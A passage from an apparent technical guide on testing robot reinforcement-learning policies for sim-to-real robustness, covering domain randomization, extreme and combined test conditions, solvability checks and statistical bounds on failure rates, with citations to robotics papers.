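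### One posture, several possible motors

A policy without memory can't adjust its commands to the dynamics until their effects show up in the current state. Holding the one-joint arm still at 30 degrees from upright takes 0.22 N·m. This requires a commanded error of 0.055 radians at the highest training gain, 0.11 at the default and 0.37 at the lowest. The policy observes the same angle and speed in all three cases, so it issues the same command.

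If the policy commands 0.11 radians, an arm with the lowest training gain starts to sink. The policy can command more once the angle has changed. This late correction is good enough in training, where every arm can lift itself from any angle. But at 0.2 times the default gain, the correction may come after the arm has passed 65 degrees.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that under domain randomization, the best policy may need to use the whole history. The biped experiment suggests how much this can matter. Dai and colleagues trained one policy on payloads of up to 20 kg, and it learned to walk on its knees, which kept it stable across the range. They scored this as 0% success because they required upright walking. Rapid motor adaptation, a method that infers a summary of the physics from recent sensor readings, reached 70% with the same ranges, though results varied widely between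 training runs.

Estimating the physics can also hurt performance. When Dai and colleagues fitted a simulator to recorded data from a slippery floor, they estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89, but the true value was 0.25. The policy trained on that estimate failed in every segment. Jayasinghe and colleagues found that a policy given a running estimate of the dynamics did much better than the plain policy on the cheetah with weak motors (7,548 against 3,612), but worse on a four-legged "ant" (3,128 against 4,542) and a humanoid (5,754 against 8,168).

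To test whether missing information caused the failures, the tester can train a second policy that receives the true ξ as an input. If this policy avoids them under the same conditions, the robot was strong enough and the first policy probably lacked the information to choose the right command. If both policies fail, the tester can train a specialist policy only at that ξ to check whether the task is possible.

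### Rare disasters barely move the average

Training a policy to maximize average return can leave rare failures uncorrected. In ErgoReacher, about 39 training episodes have every parameter in the lower half of its range. If the arm got trapped in all of them, the average return would fall by only 0.4% of the difference between a good episode's return and a trapped one's. A slightly faster reach in all the other episodes can make up for that.

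Failures can therefore persist inside the training ranges. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested a policy for TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, in 2,048 simulated episodes with the same randomization as in training. It failed in 120 of them. A policy trained with random disturbances to the joint torques failed in only 6 under the same conditions, so nearly all of the 120 failures were avoidable. Training maximized an average for both policies, so the objective alone can't explain the difference between them, but a policy can have a good average and still fail in about 6% of episodes.

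In test data, this cause typically appears as a good mean score with a separate cluster of very low scores. The tester should check whether the low-scoring episodes have similar values of ξ and whether they fail again with new random seeds. If both are true, the policy has a weak region. Failures scattered evenly across the range of ξ are more likely to come from unlucky starting states or pushes.

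### Resets and short episodes hide the cost

A reset turns a permanent failure into a brief one. Suppose a cautious policy earns 1 point per step and never gets stuck. A hasty policy earns 1.1 points per step but has a 0.1% chance at each step of getting stuck, after which it earns nothing. Without discounting, their expected scores are:

| Steps without a reset | Cautious policy | Hasty policy | Chance that the hasty policy is stuck by the end |
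|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 105 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 695 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,100 | More than 99.9% |

Training with 100-step episodes, the length used in ErgoReacher, would favour the hasty policy, and so would a test of that length if the tester looked only at the score. To avoid this, the tester can run some episodes for as long as the robot will work without help, and plot the share of stuck robots against time.

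Ending an episode at the moment of failure also keeps the states that follow out of training. Cha and colleagues stopped a training episode when any part of the humanoid except its feet touched something it shouldn't, or when its body left a set range of heights. After a real fall, the policy is therefore issuing commands in unfamiliar states, with no practice at standing up. If a policy loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, ending the episode early also ends the penalties, so falling over can improve its score.

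Some failures develop too slowly to appear in an ordinary training episode. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot carry 5 kg at one metre a second. With a standard learned policy, a motor overheated and the robot shut down after 19 minutes. A 20-second episode, the maximum in the TOCABI training, covers less than 2% of that time. Discounting also makes distant penalties very small. At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, a penalty 20 seconds away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one. Ségas and colleagues instead penalized the temperature that each motor would eventually reach at its current effort, which a policy can influence within a single stride. Their robot then walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty.

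A simulator learned from recordings can miss failures, just as a short episode can. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators trained on 10,000 recorded steps of a walking robot, none of which contained a fall. In some of these simulators, the policies being tested fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes run in a physics engine.

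### Within the limit in every simulator, over it in reality

A designer can try to rule out disasters by adding a safety limit. Each step then has a reward and a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average total cost at or below a limit d. The appendix to *SPiDR* gives a counterexample in which a policy trained this way exceeds the limit in the real world, however closely the simulators match it.

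The problem has three states and two actions. The agent starts in s₀, where it receives no reward and pays no cost. After one step it moves to s₁ or s₂ and stays there for ever. Every step in s₁ brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and s₂ brings neither. The actions, a₁ and a₂, affect only the chance of ending up in s₁. With ε for a small number, at most ¼, the chances are:

| Action | Chance of s₁ in every simulator | Chance of s₁ in reality |
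|---|---|---|
| a₁ | ½ + ε | ½ + 2ε |
| a₂ | ½ | ½ + ε |

Each simulator is wrong by ε for either action, and ε can be as small as one likes. An agent that reaches s₁ pays a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The budget is:

d = γ/(1 − γ) × (½ + ε)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the budget is 99 × 0.55 = 54.45, and the expected costs are:

| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
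| a₁ | 54.45, exactly on budget | 59.40, over budget |
| a₂ | 49.50 | 54.45, exactly on budget |

In this problem the expected reward equals the expected cost, so a₁ also earns more. Training therefore always chooses a₁, which exceeds the budget by 9% in reality, instead of the safe choice, a₂. Changing how often training uses each simulator makes no difference, because the simulators all have the same transition probabilities.

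The result assumes that all the simulators underestimate the danger and that the budget leaves no margin for error. Averaging over the simulators has no effect here because they are identical. It does matter if half of them match reality exactly. The average chance of reaching s₁ is then 57.5% for a₁ and 52.5% for a₂, and training can meet the budget on average by choosing each action half the time. The real cost of this mixture is 56.9, which is still over the budget. Requiring the policy to meet the budget in every simulator would force it to choose a₂ and keep it within the limit.

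The counterexample disproves a guarantee, but it does not show that small errors cause large violations. At ε = 0.001, the real cost is only 0.2% over budget. The hardware results from As and colleagues are more worrying. On a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, policies trained with domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. A tester would not have found this kind of error by checking whether the training simulators agreed. Detecting it takes measurements from the robot, or a simulator built on different assumptions.

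### Motor effects that no training range covers

Motor modelling errors are a likely source of such shared optimism. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, criticizes simulators for treating motors as perfect sources of torque. Yamamori and colleagues list what this leaves out, including friction, slack and flexibility in the gears, torque limits and delays. Many of these effects make the real joint weaker or slower than the simulated one.

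Widening the randomization ranges may not help, for a reason that Cha and colleagues set out mathematically. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding an extra torque at the joints:

default dynamics = commanded torque + τ(s, ξ)

Here "default dynamics" means the torques the unmodified simulator needs to produce the motion. The extra torque τ depends on the state s and the parameters ξ, and the simulator's equations determine its form. For example, a spring produces a torque proportional to displacement, which no damping value can reproduce at a stationary joint.

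Cha and colleagues tested the effect of gear flexibility by adding springs to the humanoid's joints in a second simulator, with a stiffness of 250 N·m per radian. They commanded three policies, trained with ordinary domain randomization and differing only in their random seeds, to walk at 0.8 metres a second. Two collapsed, and the third stayed upright but did not move forward. Policies trained with random torque disturbances still walked at 0.36 metres a second on average, so walking was still possible with the springs. All the policies had a network that summarized past observations, which shows that memory is not enough when the new effect is unlike anything in training. The springs only approximate real gear flexibility, because they pulled each joint back to its starting angle, whereas a flexible gear sits between the motor and the link.

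On the real humanoid, all the policies trained with ordinary randomization fell while crossing a soft gym mat, and all those trained with torque disturbances got across. This confirms that effects missing from training can cause real falls, although the missing effect here was in the ground, not the motors.

A motor can also deliver less torque the faster it turns, because its spinning generates a voltage that opposes its supply. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, trained one sprinting policy with this limit and one without it. The policy trained without it learned to rely on torque the real motors could not produce. In a second simulator with realistic limits, its top speed was 11.0 metres a second instead of 12.4, and a measure of how violently the body pitched and rolled was 21% higher. Tao and colleagues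 did not count falls.

All the joints share one battery, and its voltage sags under load. At 80% of the normal voltage, every motor has 80% of its normal maximum torque and top speed. The robot therefore loses torque and speed when it is working hardest, an effect that a simulator misses if it picks a motor strength once and keeps it for the whole episode. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) reports that a humanoid trained without a battery model drew so much current when jumping up that its voltage dropped too low and it browned out. After the researchers modelled the sag and penalized it in training, the robot did not brown out in any hardware trial.

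A tester can look for these effects by comparing the torque the policy commands with the torque the joint delivers at several speeds, loads and temperatures. If the ratio of delivered to commanded torque stays constant, a randomized motor strength can represent the loss. If the ratio drops during fast or strenuous movements, the simulator must model that drop, because a policy that passes every test at constant motor strength can still fall during a hard push.

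## Choosing the extreme conditions to test

A tester can use torque measurements from the real joints to estimate how far the robot may depart from its simulator, then use that estimate to set up held-out environments. The test values need to be far enough outside the training ranges to reveal failures that would otherwise appear after deployment, but not so extreme that every policy fails, because then the test can't separate good policies from bad ones.

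### From the robot to a list of test values

A test plan needs interpolation, with new parameter values inside the training ranges, as well as extrapolation, with values outside them. One workable procedure is:

1. List the dynamics parameters that can differ between the simulator and the robot during its working life, including any that stayed fixed in training.
2. Estimate each parameter's range in deployment from measurements, data sheets and expected wear.
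3. Write the training range beside it. Any part of the deployment range that lies outside the training range needs extrapolation tests.
4. Choose test values inside the training range, on its edges and at several distances beyond both ends.
5. Add combinations of parameters.
6. Run the policy, and check whether the conditions in which it failed were solvable.
7. Hide some conditions from the people who train the policy. Once they have used a condition to choose between policies, it is no longer held out.

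Estimating the deployment range takes the most care, because separate losses multiply. Suppose the battery is at 80% of its normal voltage, heat has reduced the motor's torque by 10%, and worn gears waste another 10%. The joint then has 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of its normal strength. A tester who considered only the battery would not test below 80%.

Logs from the real machine help set the range of conditions to test. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of training methods and robustness tests, groups the conditions for a simulated two-armed robot into four levels of severity. The real robot's delay in hardware logs was 83 milliseconds, which was the second level, so the two harsher levels go beyond what was recorded in use.

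It is usually better to space test values by ratio than by difference, since doubling a mass is as big a change as halving it. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the mass or friction of simulated walking robots by 1.5 to the power λ, with λ between −2 and 2, which gives factors from 0.44 to 2.25. It uses factors from 0.66 to 1.52 for training, and tests extrapolation with factors from 0.44 to 0.53 and from 1.95 to 2.25.

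The gaps between these bands keep the tests well outside the training range, which suits a comparison of training methods. For a deployment decision, the gaps themselves often matter most. The one-joint arm in the previous section lost its lifting power in such a gap, at 0.22 times the default gain. A single test at 0.2 would reveal the failure but not where it begins. Tests at 0.28, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21 would show that it begins between 0.23 and 0.21.

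The tests should reach at least the worst value expected in use, with an allowance for measurement error. The tester can then make the conditions more extreme until the policy fails or the task becomes impossible. If the worst expected motor strength is 65% of normal, a policy that first fails at 40% has a comfortable margin, while one that first fails at 62% has almost none.

An extreme condition can scale a physical property such as friction, or it can restrict how a robot is able to move. According to *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ODRL benchmark tests simulated robots at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times their usual friction, and also narrows the rotation range of selected joints to imitate damage. The narrower range makes some movements impossible, so a policy that depends on them needs a different way of moving.

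### The default, random and extreme versions

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao et al., 2018) set out an early protocol for such tests. It uses three versions of each of six simulated tasks. In the default version, the parameters never change. The random version draws each parameter uniformly from an interval around its default, as in uniform domain randomization. The extreme version draws each parameter from two further intervals, just below and just above the interval used in the random version.

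For Hopper, a one-legged robot with three motors, the values were:

| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (multiplies the motor forces) | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the extreme version, all three parameters (power, density and friction) lie outside their random intervals at once. If the random version is a box with these parameters as its dimensions, the extreme version is eight smaller boxes at its corners, one for each combination of low and high values.

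Packer and colleagues trained policies on each version and tested them on all three, which gives nine success rates per task. They reduced these to three scores:

- **Default:** the success rate after training and testing on the default version.
- **Interpolation:** the success rate after training and testing on the random version.
- **Extrapolation:** the geometric mean of three success rates, which is the cube root of their product. The three are default training with random tests, default training with extreme tests, and random training with extreme tests.

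PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm, produced these results with a feed-forward network, meaning one without memory:

| Score | Average over six tasks | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 78.2% | 85.5% |
| Interpolation | 70.6% | 39.7% |
| Extrapolation | 48.4% | 10.4% |

On Hopper, the policy failed in about 60% of tests under conditions drawn from its own training ranges. An engineer who tested only the extremes might blame extrapolation for a weakness the policy already had within those ranges.

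Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. A score of 48.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often a deployed robot would succeed.

### What the extrapolation score leaves out

Two of the three success rates in the extrapolation score come from policies trained without varied physics. Anyone deploying a policy trained with domain randomization needs the third rate, from random training and extreme tests, but the paper's tables list only the combined score. Hopper's score of about 10.4 could come from rates of 30%, 10% and 3.7%, in the order given above, or from rates of 30%, 1% and 37%. The randomized policy would succeed ten times as often in the second case. The geometric mean also drops to zero if any one of the rates is zero.

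An agent can also fail a test without reaching an irrecoverable state. Hopper succeeds if it covers 20 metres within 1,000 steps, so a robot that falls and a robot that hops too slowly both fail. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to get up a hill within 110 steps, so a car that arrives unharmed at step 111 fails. The protocol can test for catastrophic failures only if the tester replaces these goals with the written definition of a failure set and a recovery test.

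A high success rate can also hide safety violations. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open a drawer and set a budget for how much it could strain its joint limits. A policy trained with PPO and domain randomization opened the drawer in 99.6% of tests but exceeded the budget in all of them. Another policy, trained with the safety method from *SPiDR*, opened the drawer just as often and stayed within budget 84% of the time.

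In MountainCar, PPO scored higher on extrapolation (90.2%) than on interpolation (84.1%), so the extreme conditions seemed easier than the ordinary ones. Packer and colleagues plotted the rewards against the parameters and found the highest rewards in the extreme regions. The largest of these regions had a strong push, which takes the car up the hill in a few steps. Testers therefore have to find out which direction of change is dangerous, not just choose values far from the ordinary ones.

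Averaging over all eight corners of the Hopper test has the same drawback. About one extreme episode in eight combines weak motors, a heavy body and low friction, and another one in eight combines strong motors, a light body and high friction. A policy that always fails in one corner and never in the others scores 87.5%. Reporting each corner separately requires no extra data, because the simulator already records the parameters.

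### Single changes and combinations

The corner design also never tests 75% of the parameter combinations within Hopper's outer limits. These combinations have one or two parameters outside their random intervals and the rest inside. The remaining 25% consists of the training box (11%) and the corner boxes (14%). The untested group includes a hopper with weak motors but ordinary weight and friction, even though real robots often depart from their specifications because a single part is worn.

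Chen and colleagues' main set of tests has the opposite gap because it changes one factor at a time. For Hopper, they multiplied gravity, the body's dimensions or the motor strength by 0.9 and 1.1, then 0.8 and 1.2, and so on to 0.6 and 1.4. This makes it easy to see which factor causes failures, but it would miss the failure of an arm that can cope with a weak shoulder or a weak elbow but not both.

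A tester can cover both kinds of failure with a moderate number of conditions. With a low and a high test value for each of the eight ErgoReacher parameters, the count is:

| Type of condition | How many |
|---|---|
| One parameter low or high, the others at default | 16 |
| Two parameters low or high, the others at default | 112 |
| All eight parameters low or high | 256 |

The ErgoReacher test that trapped the arm was one of the 256. Testing all 384 conditions is manageable in a simulator, even though each needs repeated trials, with more trials needed for a more precise failure rate. With 20 parameters, there would be 760 pairs of values but more than a million corners, so the tester would have to sample the corners or use an automated search. An automated search can also look for failures in the interior that corner tests would miss.

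Knowing how the robot works can help decide which combinations to test first. A heavy load makes the motors work harder, which heats them and drains the battery, so a heavy load with hot motors and a low battery should be tested before combinations with no common cause. Training usually draws each condition independently at random, so this combination comes up far less often than it will in use.

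### How current methods perform

Training methods designed for robustness lose much of their advantage in harsh conditions. Chen and colleagues compared 14 of them with six standard methods across 220 altered conditions, normalizing scores so that 100 equals a reference score such as an expert's. The robust methods led by 10.3 points in the mildest quarter of the severity scale but by 5.1 in the harshest, where both groups scored lower. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had already reported significant deficiencies in both standard and robust methods on a benchmark of more than 60 tasks.

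Changing several conditions at once hurt performance the most. Chen and colleagues tested the two strongest methods from their comparison on Hopper with several combined changes, including friction between 0.38 and 1.06 times normal, motor strength between 0.84 and 1.14 times normal, occasional pushes, and a delay of one or two steps. Both methods scored less than half of their scores in unaltered conditions, although no motor lost more than 16% of its strength. Neither policy had trained with randomized physics (domain randomization), which might have helped.

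For the Unitree G1, a humanoid, Chen and colleagues used training ranges adapted from a real robot project and tested just beyond them:

| Parameter | Training range | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of the links | 0.7 to 1.3 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
| Centre of mass, forwards or backwards | Up to 0.1 m from normal | 0.15 m forwards |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 20 to 60 milliseconds | 80 milliseconds |

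Another test measured how many simulated robots were still going after 20 seconds with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of these episodes, so ranking by return would have favored policies that usually fail under these delays.

### When nobody could have landed

We learn little about a policy from its failure under extreme conditions if no policy could have succeeded. For example, the lunar lander from the previous section has a default engine strength of 13. Besides the practical limit of about 8, Mehta and colleagues give a strict limit of 7.5, below which the task is unsolvable if everything else stays the same.

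A simple calculation suggests why the two limits differ. Suppose that at 7.5 the engine's full thrust just balances the lander's weight. Only thrust beyond that weight can slow the descent. This surplus is 73% of the weight at the default but 7% at 8, so at 8 the lander needs 11 times as much height to lose the same speed. It could land from a slow, high approach, but such an approach may never occur in the game.

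Including impossible conditions also spoils training. When Mehta and colleagues let the strength vary between 6 and 20, active domain randomization produced degenerate policies. The method gives extra training to conditions in which the policy does badly, but below 7.5 extra training can't help. Raising the lower limit to 8 spread the training conditions more evenly. The final tests used strengths from 8 to 11, the hard end of the new training range, so they tested interpolation.

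The same question arises for the new benchmark, where Chen and colleagues' weakest engine in a version of this game has 0.6 times the default power. If the default is still 13, the weakest engine's power is 7.8, which falls between Mehta and colleagues' two limits. A low score at that setting could be due to the weak engine rather than the agent, and a solvability check would show which.

Assuming that every failure was unavoidable is just as bad a mistake. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy task in which 9.99% of starting positions are impossible to solve and only 0.01% are difficult but solvable. An ordinary policy may fail in both groups, but training can help only in the second, which is about a thousand times rarer.

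### Three ways to check

| Check | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Force or energy bound | That a condition is impossible, if the bound covers every sequence of actions | Usually, that a condition is solvable |
| Specialist policy, trained only on the test condition | That the simulated condition is solvable, if the specialist succeeds | That the condition is impossible, if the specialist fails |
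| Reachability analysis | Either, within the accuracy of the model and the grid | Anything about systems too large to compute |

**A force or energy bound** compares what the task requires with the most the robot could supply. It takes minutes and needs no training, so it should come first. The bound can make a feasible task look impossible if it leaves out a manoeuvre, such as the swing that carries the one-joint arm through the angles where its motor is too weak.

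In a few problems, one action is clearly the best, and a bound can then establish whether failure is avoidable. One example, from So and colleagues, is a car closing in on the one in front. If the car has no room to steer, the crash is avoidable only if full braking prevents it.

**A specialist policy** trains on the failed condition alone. One success shows that the condition is solvable, at least from that starting state and for the length of the run. As So and colleagues point out, this holds only for deterministic dynamics, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. With random disturbances, a single success may be luck, so the specialist has to succeed often enough to keep its failure probability within the tolerated limit.

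A specialist's failure is only weak evidence that a condition is impossible, because training may have missed a solution that exists. In one of So and colleagues' tasks, a hopper starts above two floating platforms and has to make an acrobatic recovery if it starts over the gap between them. A comparison method never learned to do this. The paper's own method at one point devoted a third of its training samples to the gap, and by the end of training its hopper stayed safe there. A tester who had only the comparison method might have concluded that recovery was impossible.

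A specialist's failure is more informative if the tester repeats the training with different random seeds, or starts from a policy that already handles slightly easier conditions and gradually makes the conditions harder. So and colleagues also counted a condition as solvable if any method in their study had kept the robot safe in it. A tester who has old policies can run the same check before training a new one.

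Success at one engine strength can sometimes imply success at many others. If a lander with an adjustable throttle can land at a strength of 9, it can also land at 12 by using less throttle. This doesn't hold for an engine that is either fully on or off, because at 12 it may be too strong for a gentle landing.

A specialist also has an advantage over the deployed policy because it never has to identify the dynamics. If the specialists succeed and every general policy fails, the robot may need memory or an extra sensor.

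**Reachability analysis** computes the viability kernel, as the trimming algorithm did for the six-position arm. The parameters can be treated as extra state variables that never change, as So and colleagues show, so one calculation covers all conditions. For a one-joint arm with an unknown gain, the calculation has three dimensions, and a grid with 100 cells per dimension has a million cells. The ErgoReacher arm, with eight state variables and eight parameters, would need 10³² cells at the same resolution. Neural networks can approximate the kernel for larger systems, but the approximation can be wrong near the kernel's boundary, where accuracy matters most for testing.

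A filter meant for training can be harmful in a test. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) first discard indoor navigation layouts with no valid path to the target, which is a proper solvability check. They then run the current policy five times in each remaining layout and keep those in which it succeeds two or three times. This second filter selects good training layouts, but a tester who used it would discard every condition in which the policy always fails.

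### An adversary that pays for impossible conditions

Solvability checks can also be part of training. In adversarial training, a program called the adversary picks conditions that make the policy score badly, and the policy learns to cope with them. An adversary that is allowed to pick impossible conditions will pick them. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a small grid world where an agent on a platform surrounded by lava has to find a hidden goal.

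The agent loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, or 15 points if it enters the lava, which ends the episode. The adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time. This made the goal impossible to reach, so the policy learned to jump into the lava immediately, a catastrophic failure that lost 15 points instead of the 20 lost by searching until the episode ended. Uniform domain randomization led to the same behaviour because most of the possible goals were in the lava.

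Lanier and colleagues' remedy begins with a minimum score, λ. A condition is λ-feasible if some policy can reach an expected return of at least λ in it. With λ = −10, every goal on the platform is feasible and every goal in the lava is not. Training then goes through these steps:

1. Propose new conditions at random.
2. Train a separate specialist policy on each one to estimate the best achievable return.
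3. If that return is below λ, give the adversary a large penalty for choosing the condition. Otherwise, reward the adversary when the main policy scores badly in it.
4. Find the mix of conditions that is best for the adversary and the mix of existing policies that is best against it.
5. Train a new policy against the adversary's mix, add it to the collection, and return to step 1.

In the lava world, the resulting agent searched the platform and had the best worst-case score across feasible goals. On three simulated robots subject to random horizontal forces, the method gave good worst-case returns in feasible conditions at every λ tested. Domain randomization did well at some values and poorly at others.

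To verify these results, Lanier and colleagues needed to know which forces were feasible. They divided the two parameters into an 11-by-11 grid and trained seven specialists for each cell, or 847 per robot. A grid this fine over eight parameters would have 214 million cells, so in most projects a tester can train specialists only for conditions in which the policy has failed.

The method searches for conditions at random. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which becomes serious when there are many parameters. According to So and colleagues, training a specialist for every condition also takes a lot of computation, and a specialist trained from scratch may miss a solution that builds on easier cases. The adversary would then avoid a solvable condition, and the policy would never train on it. Their own method instead sends 88% of its training episodes to conditions it currently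 classifies as infeasible, in case some are solvable.

The threshold λ also applies to average return, so a condition may pass it even if the best policy falls in one episode out of 50. For catastrophic failures, it is safer to call a condition feasible only if some policy can keep the probability of failure within the tolerated level.

### Impossible conditions still happen

Restricting training to solvable conditions assumes that the robot will meet only those. Lanier and colleagues make this assumption explicit by having the designer set the threshold λ at or below what is achievable in the real environment. But weather, worn parts and careless loading can make real conditions unsolvable. For example, So and colleagues mention a car that starts so fast in a snowstorm that it is bound to lose its grip. A driver could get into this situation, and no training can make it safe.

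An impossible condition requires an operating limit, a rule about when the robot may work. The starting state is often the easiest part to restrict. For a car on ice, a speed limit can make an impossible condition solvable. For a robot arm, the equivalent might be a maximum load or a minimum battery voltage at the start of a shift.

Unsolvable conditions belong in the test record, listed separately. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 conditions from the expected deployment range. The task is impossible in 60 of them, and the policy fails in 47 of the other 940. Its failure rate is 5% in solvable conditions and 10.7% overall. The 5% figure is useful for comparing training methods, but a customer who doesn't limit the conditions in which the agent operates would experience the 10.7% rate.

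The 60 impossible cases are also useful for checking whether the robot can still reach its exit state, for instance by sitting down before it falls.

The limit should depend on what the deployed policy can do. If a specialist can lift the arm at 50% of normal motor strength but the deployed policy starts to fail at 60%, the robot should stop working while motor strength is still somewhat above 60%. Retraining might later justify a lower limit, but only after the retrained policy has been tested.

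## Measuring how often the agent fails and how certain the figure is

An operating limit of, say, 60% motor strength makes sense only if the policy rarely fails just above it. To check this, the tester needs a failure rate for each condition and an estimate of how far the measured rate could differ from the true rate by chance.

### Similar rewards, very different failure rates

Reward during training is no substitute for a failure rate. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained policies to fly a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to a target point and hover there. Four of the policies came from versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with domain randomization. Their total rewards levelled off at comparable values. Curcio and colleagues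 then started each policy from random states and counted the episodes in which it broke a limit on position, speed or tilt:

| Version of SAC | Episodes with a violation | Lowest reward in any episode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.6% | 285 |
| With a reward for stability | 5.3% | 15 |
| With a penalty for violations | 47.6% | 128 |
| Correcting a fixed controller | 14.6% | 36 |

The lowest reward is a poor guide too, since the policy with the fewest violations also had the worst single episode.

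In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) tested 25 ready-made policies from a public collection for four simulated legged robots. Only six passed a check that their failure rate was at most 1%, and none of the four humanoid policies did.

### What to record instead

The tester should record whether the agent failed in each episode, using the written definition of failure, and report the number of failures and trials for each condition. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two policies on a pancake task, one with 15 successes in 18 attempts (83%) and the other with 11 in 17 (65%). It estimates an 11% probability that the second policy is better. If the percentages were the same over ten times as many attempts, there would be almost no doubt that the first policy is better.

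The average time to failure can mislead because some robots never fail during the test. Suppose 100 robots run for a minute and ten fall, on average after 5 seconds. The 5-second figure leaves out the 90 that are still standing. The share that has fallen by 1, 10 and 60 seconds is a better measure. If all the falls come early, a longer run may add little risk, but if 10% of the remaining robots fall every minute, almost none will be standing after an hour.

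Failures also need a separate count for each level of severity, because averaging 99 harmless slumps with one serious injury would obscure the injury.

The report should name the worst conditions, but the tester should first repeat them with new random seeds. Suppose a policy fails 2% of the time in each of the 384 conditions of the ErgoReacher test plan, and the tester runs 25 episodes per condition. About five conditions will show three or more failures by chance, an apparent failure rate of at least 12%.

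### No failures in n trials

A clean run is compatible with a failure rate well above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate were above this bound, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, approximates the bound as 3/n, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

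| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 299 is the smallest whole number n that satisfies 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This bound covers one condition, or one stated mix of conditions. To have 95% confidence that all 384 bounds hold at once, a tester can divide the 5% by 384, which raises the requirement to 891 clean trials per condition.

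The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests in which some trials fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to bound the failure probability of policies whose inner workings the tester can't see. With k failures, the upper bound is the failure probability at which there is a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer failures. A tester who allows one failure needs 473 trials to bound the rate at 1%. The tester has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because continuing to 473 trials after seeing a failure in a 299-trial test gives a bad policy two chances to pass.

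Comparing the failure rates of two policies takes more trials than putting a bound on the failure rate of one. According to *Physical AI*, a test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. By the same kind of calculation, telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 trials per policy.

### Five policies with five resets each

Mehta and colleagues call their 25 simulated trials and 125 attempts on the real robot independent, but both sets came from five separately trained policies. Even if every trial had succeeded, the upper bounds of 11.3% and 2.4% on the failure rate would not apply to the one policy an operator deploys. That policy would have had only five trials in simulation and 25 on the robot at each torque setting, which give bounds of 45.1% and 11.3%.

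The trials are not independent because trials of the same policy share its weaknesses. Suppose each training run has a 20% chance of producing a policy that always gets stuck, and otherwise produces one that never does. The average failure rate is then 20%, and 25 independent trials at that rate would all succeed only 0.4% of the time. But there is a 33% chance that none of five policies is bad, in which case all 25 trials would succeed, as would all 125 on the robot.

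Training seeds can make a large difference in practice. Only one of Cha and colleagues' three humanoid policies stayed upright on springy joints. A tester therefore needs to test many policies to judge a training method, and to run many trials to judge a single policy.

*Physical AI* warns that real trials can also be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. A tester who runs twenty-five attempts in one afternoon, with the same battery and warm motors, learns little about how the robot will perform on a cold morning. *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode to keep the trials independent. On hardware, the tester can spread the trials over several days, batteries and robots.

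### One accident in 100 million miles

Measuring the rate of very rare failures takes an impractical number of trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a company that decides one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, and the company has to drive it at least that far to be reasonably confident that the rate is that low.

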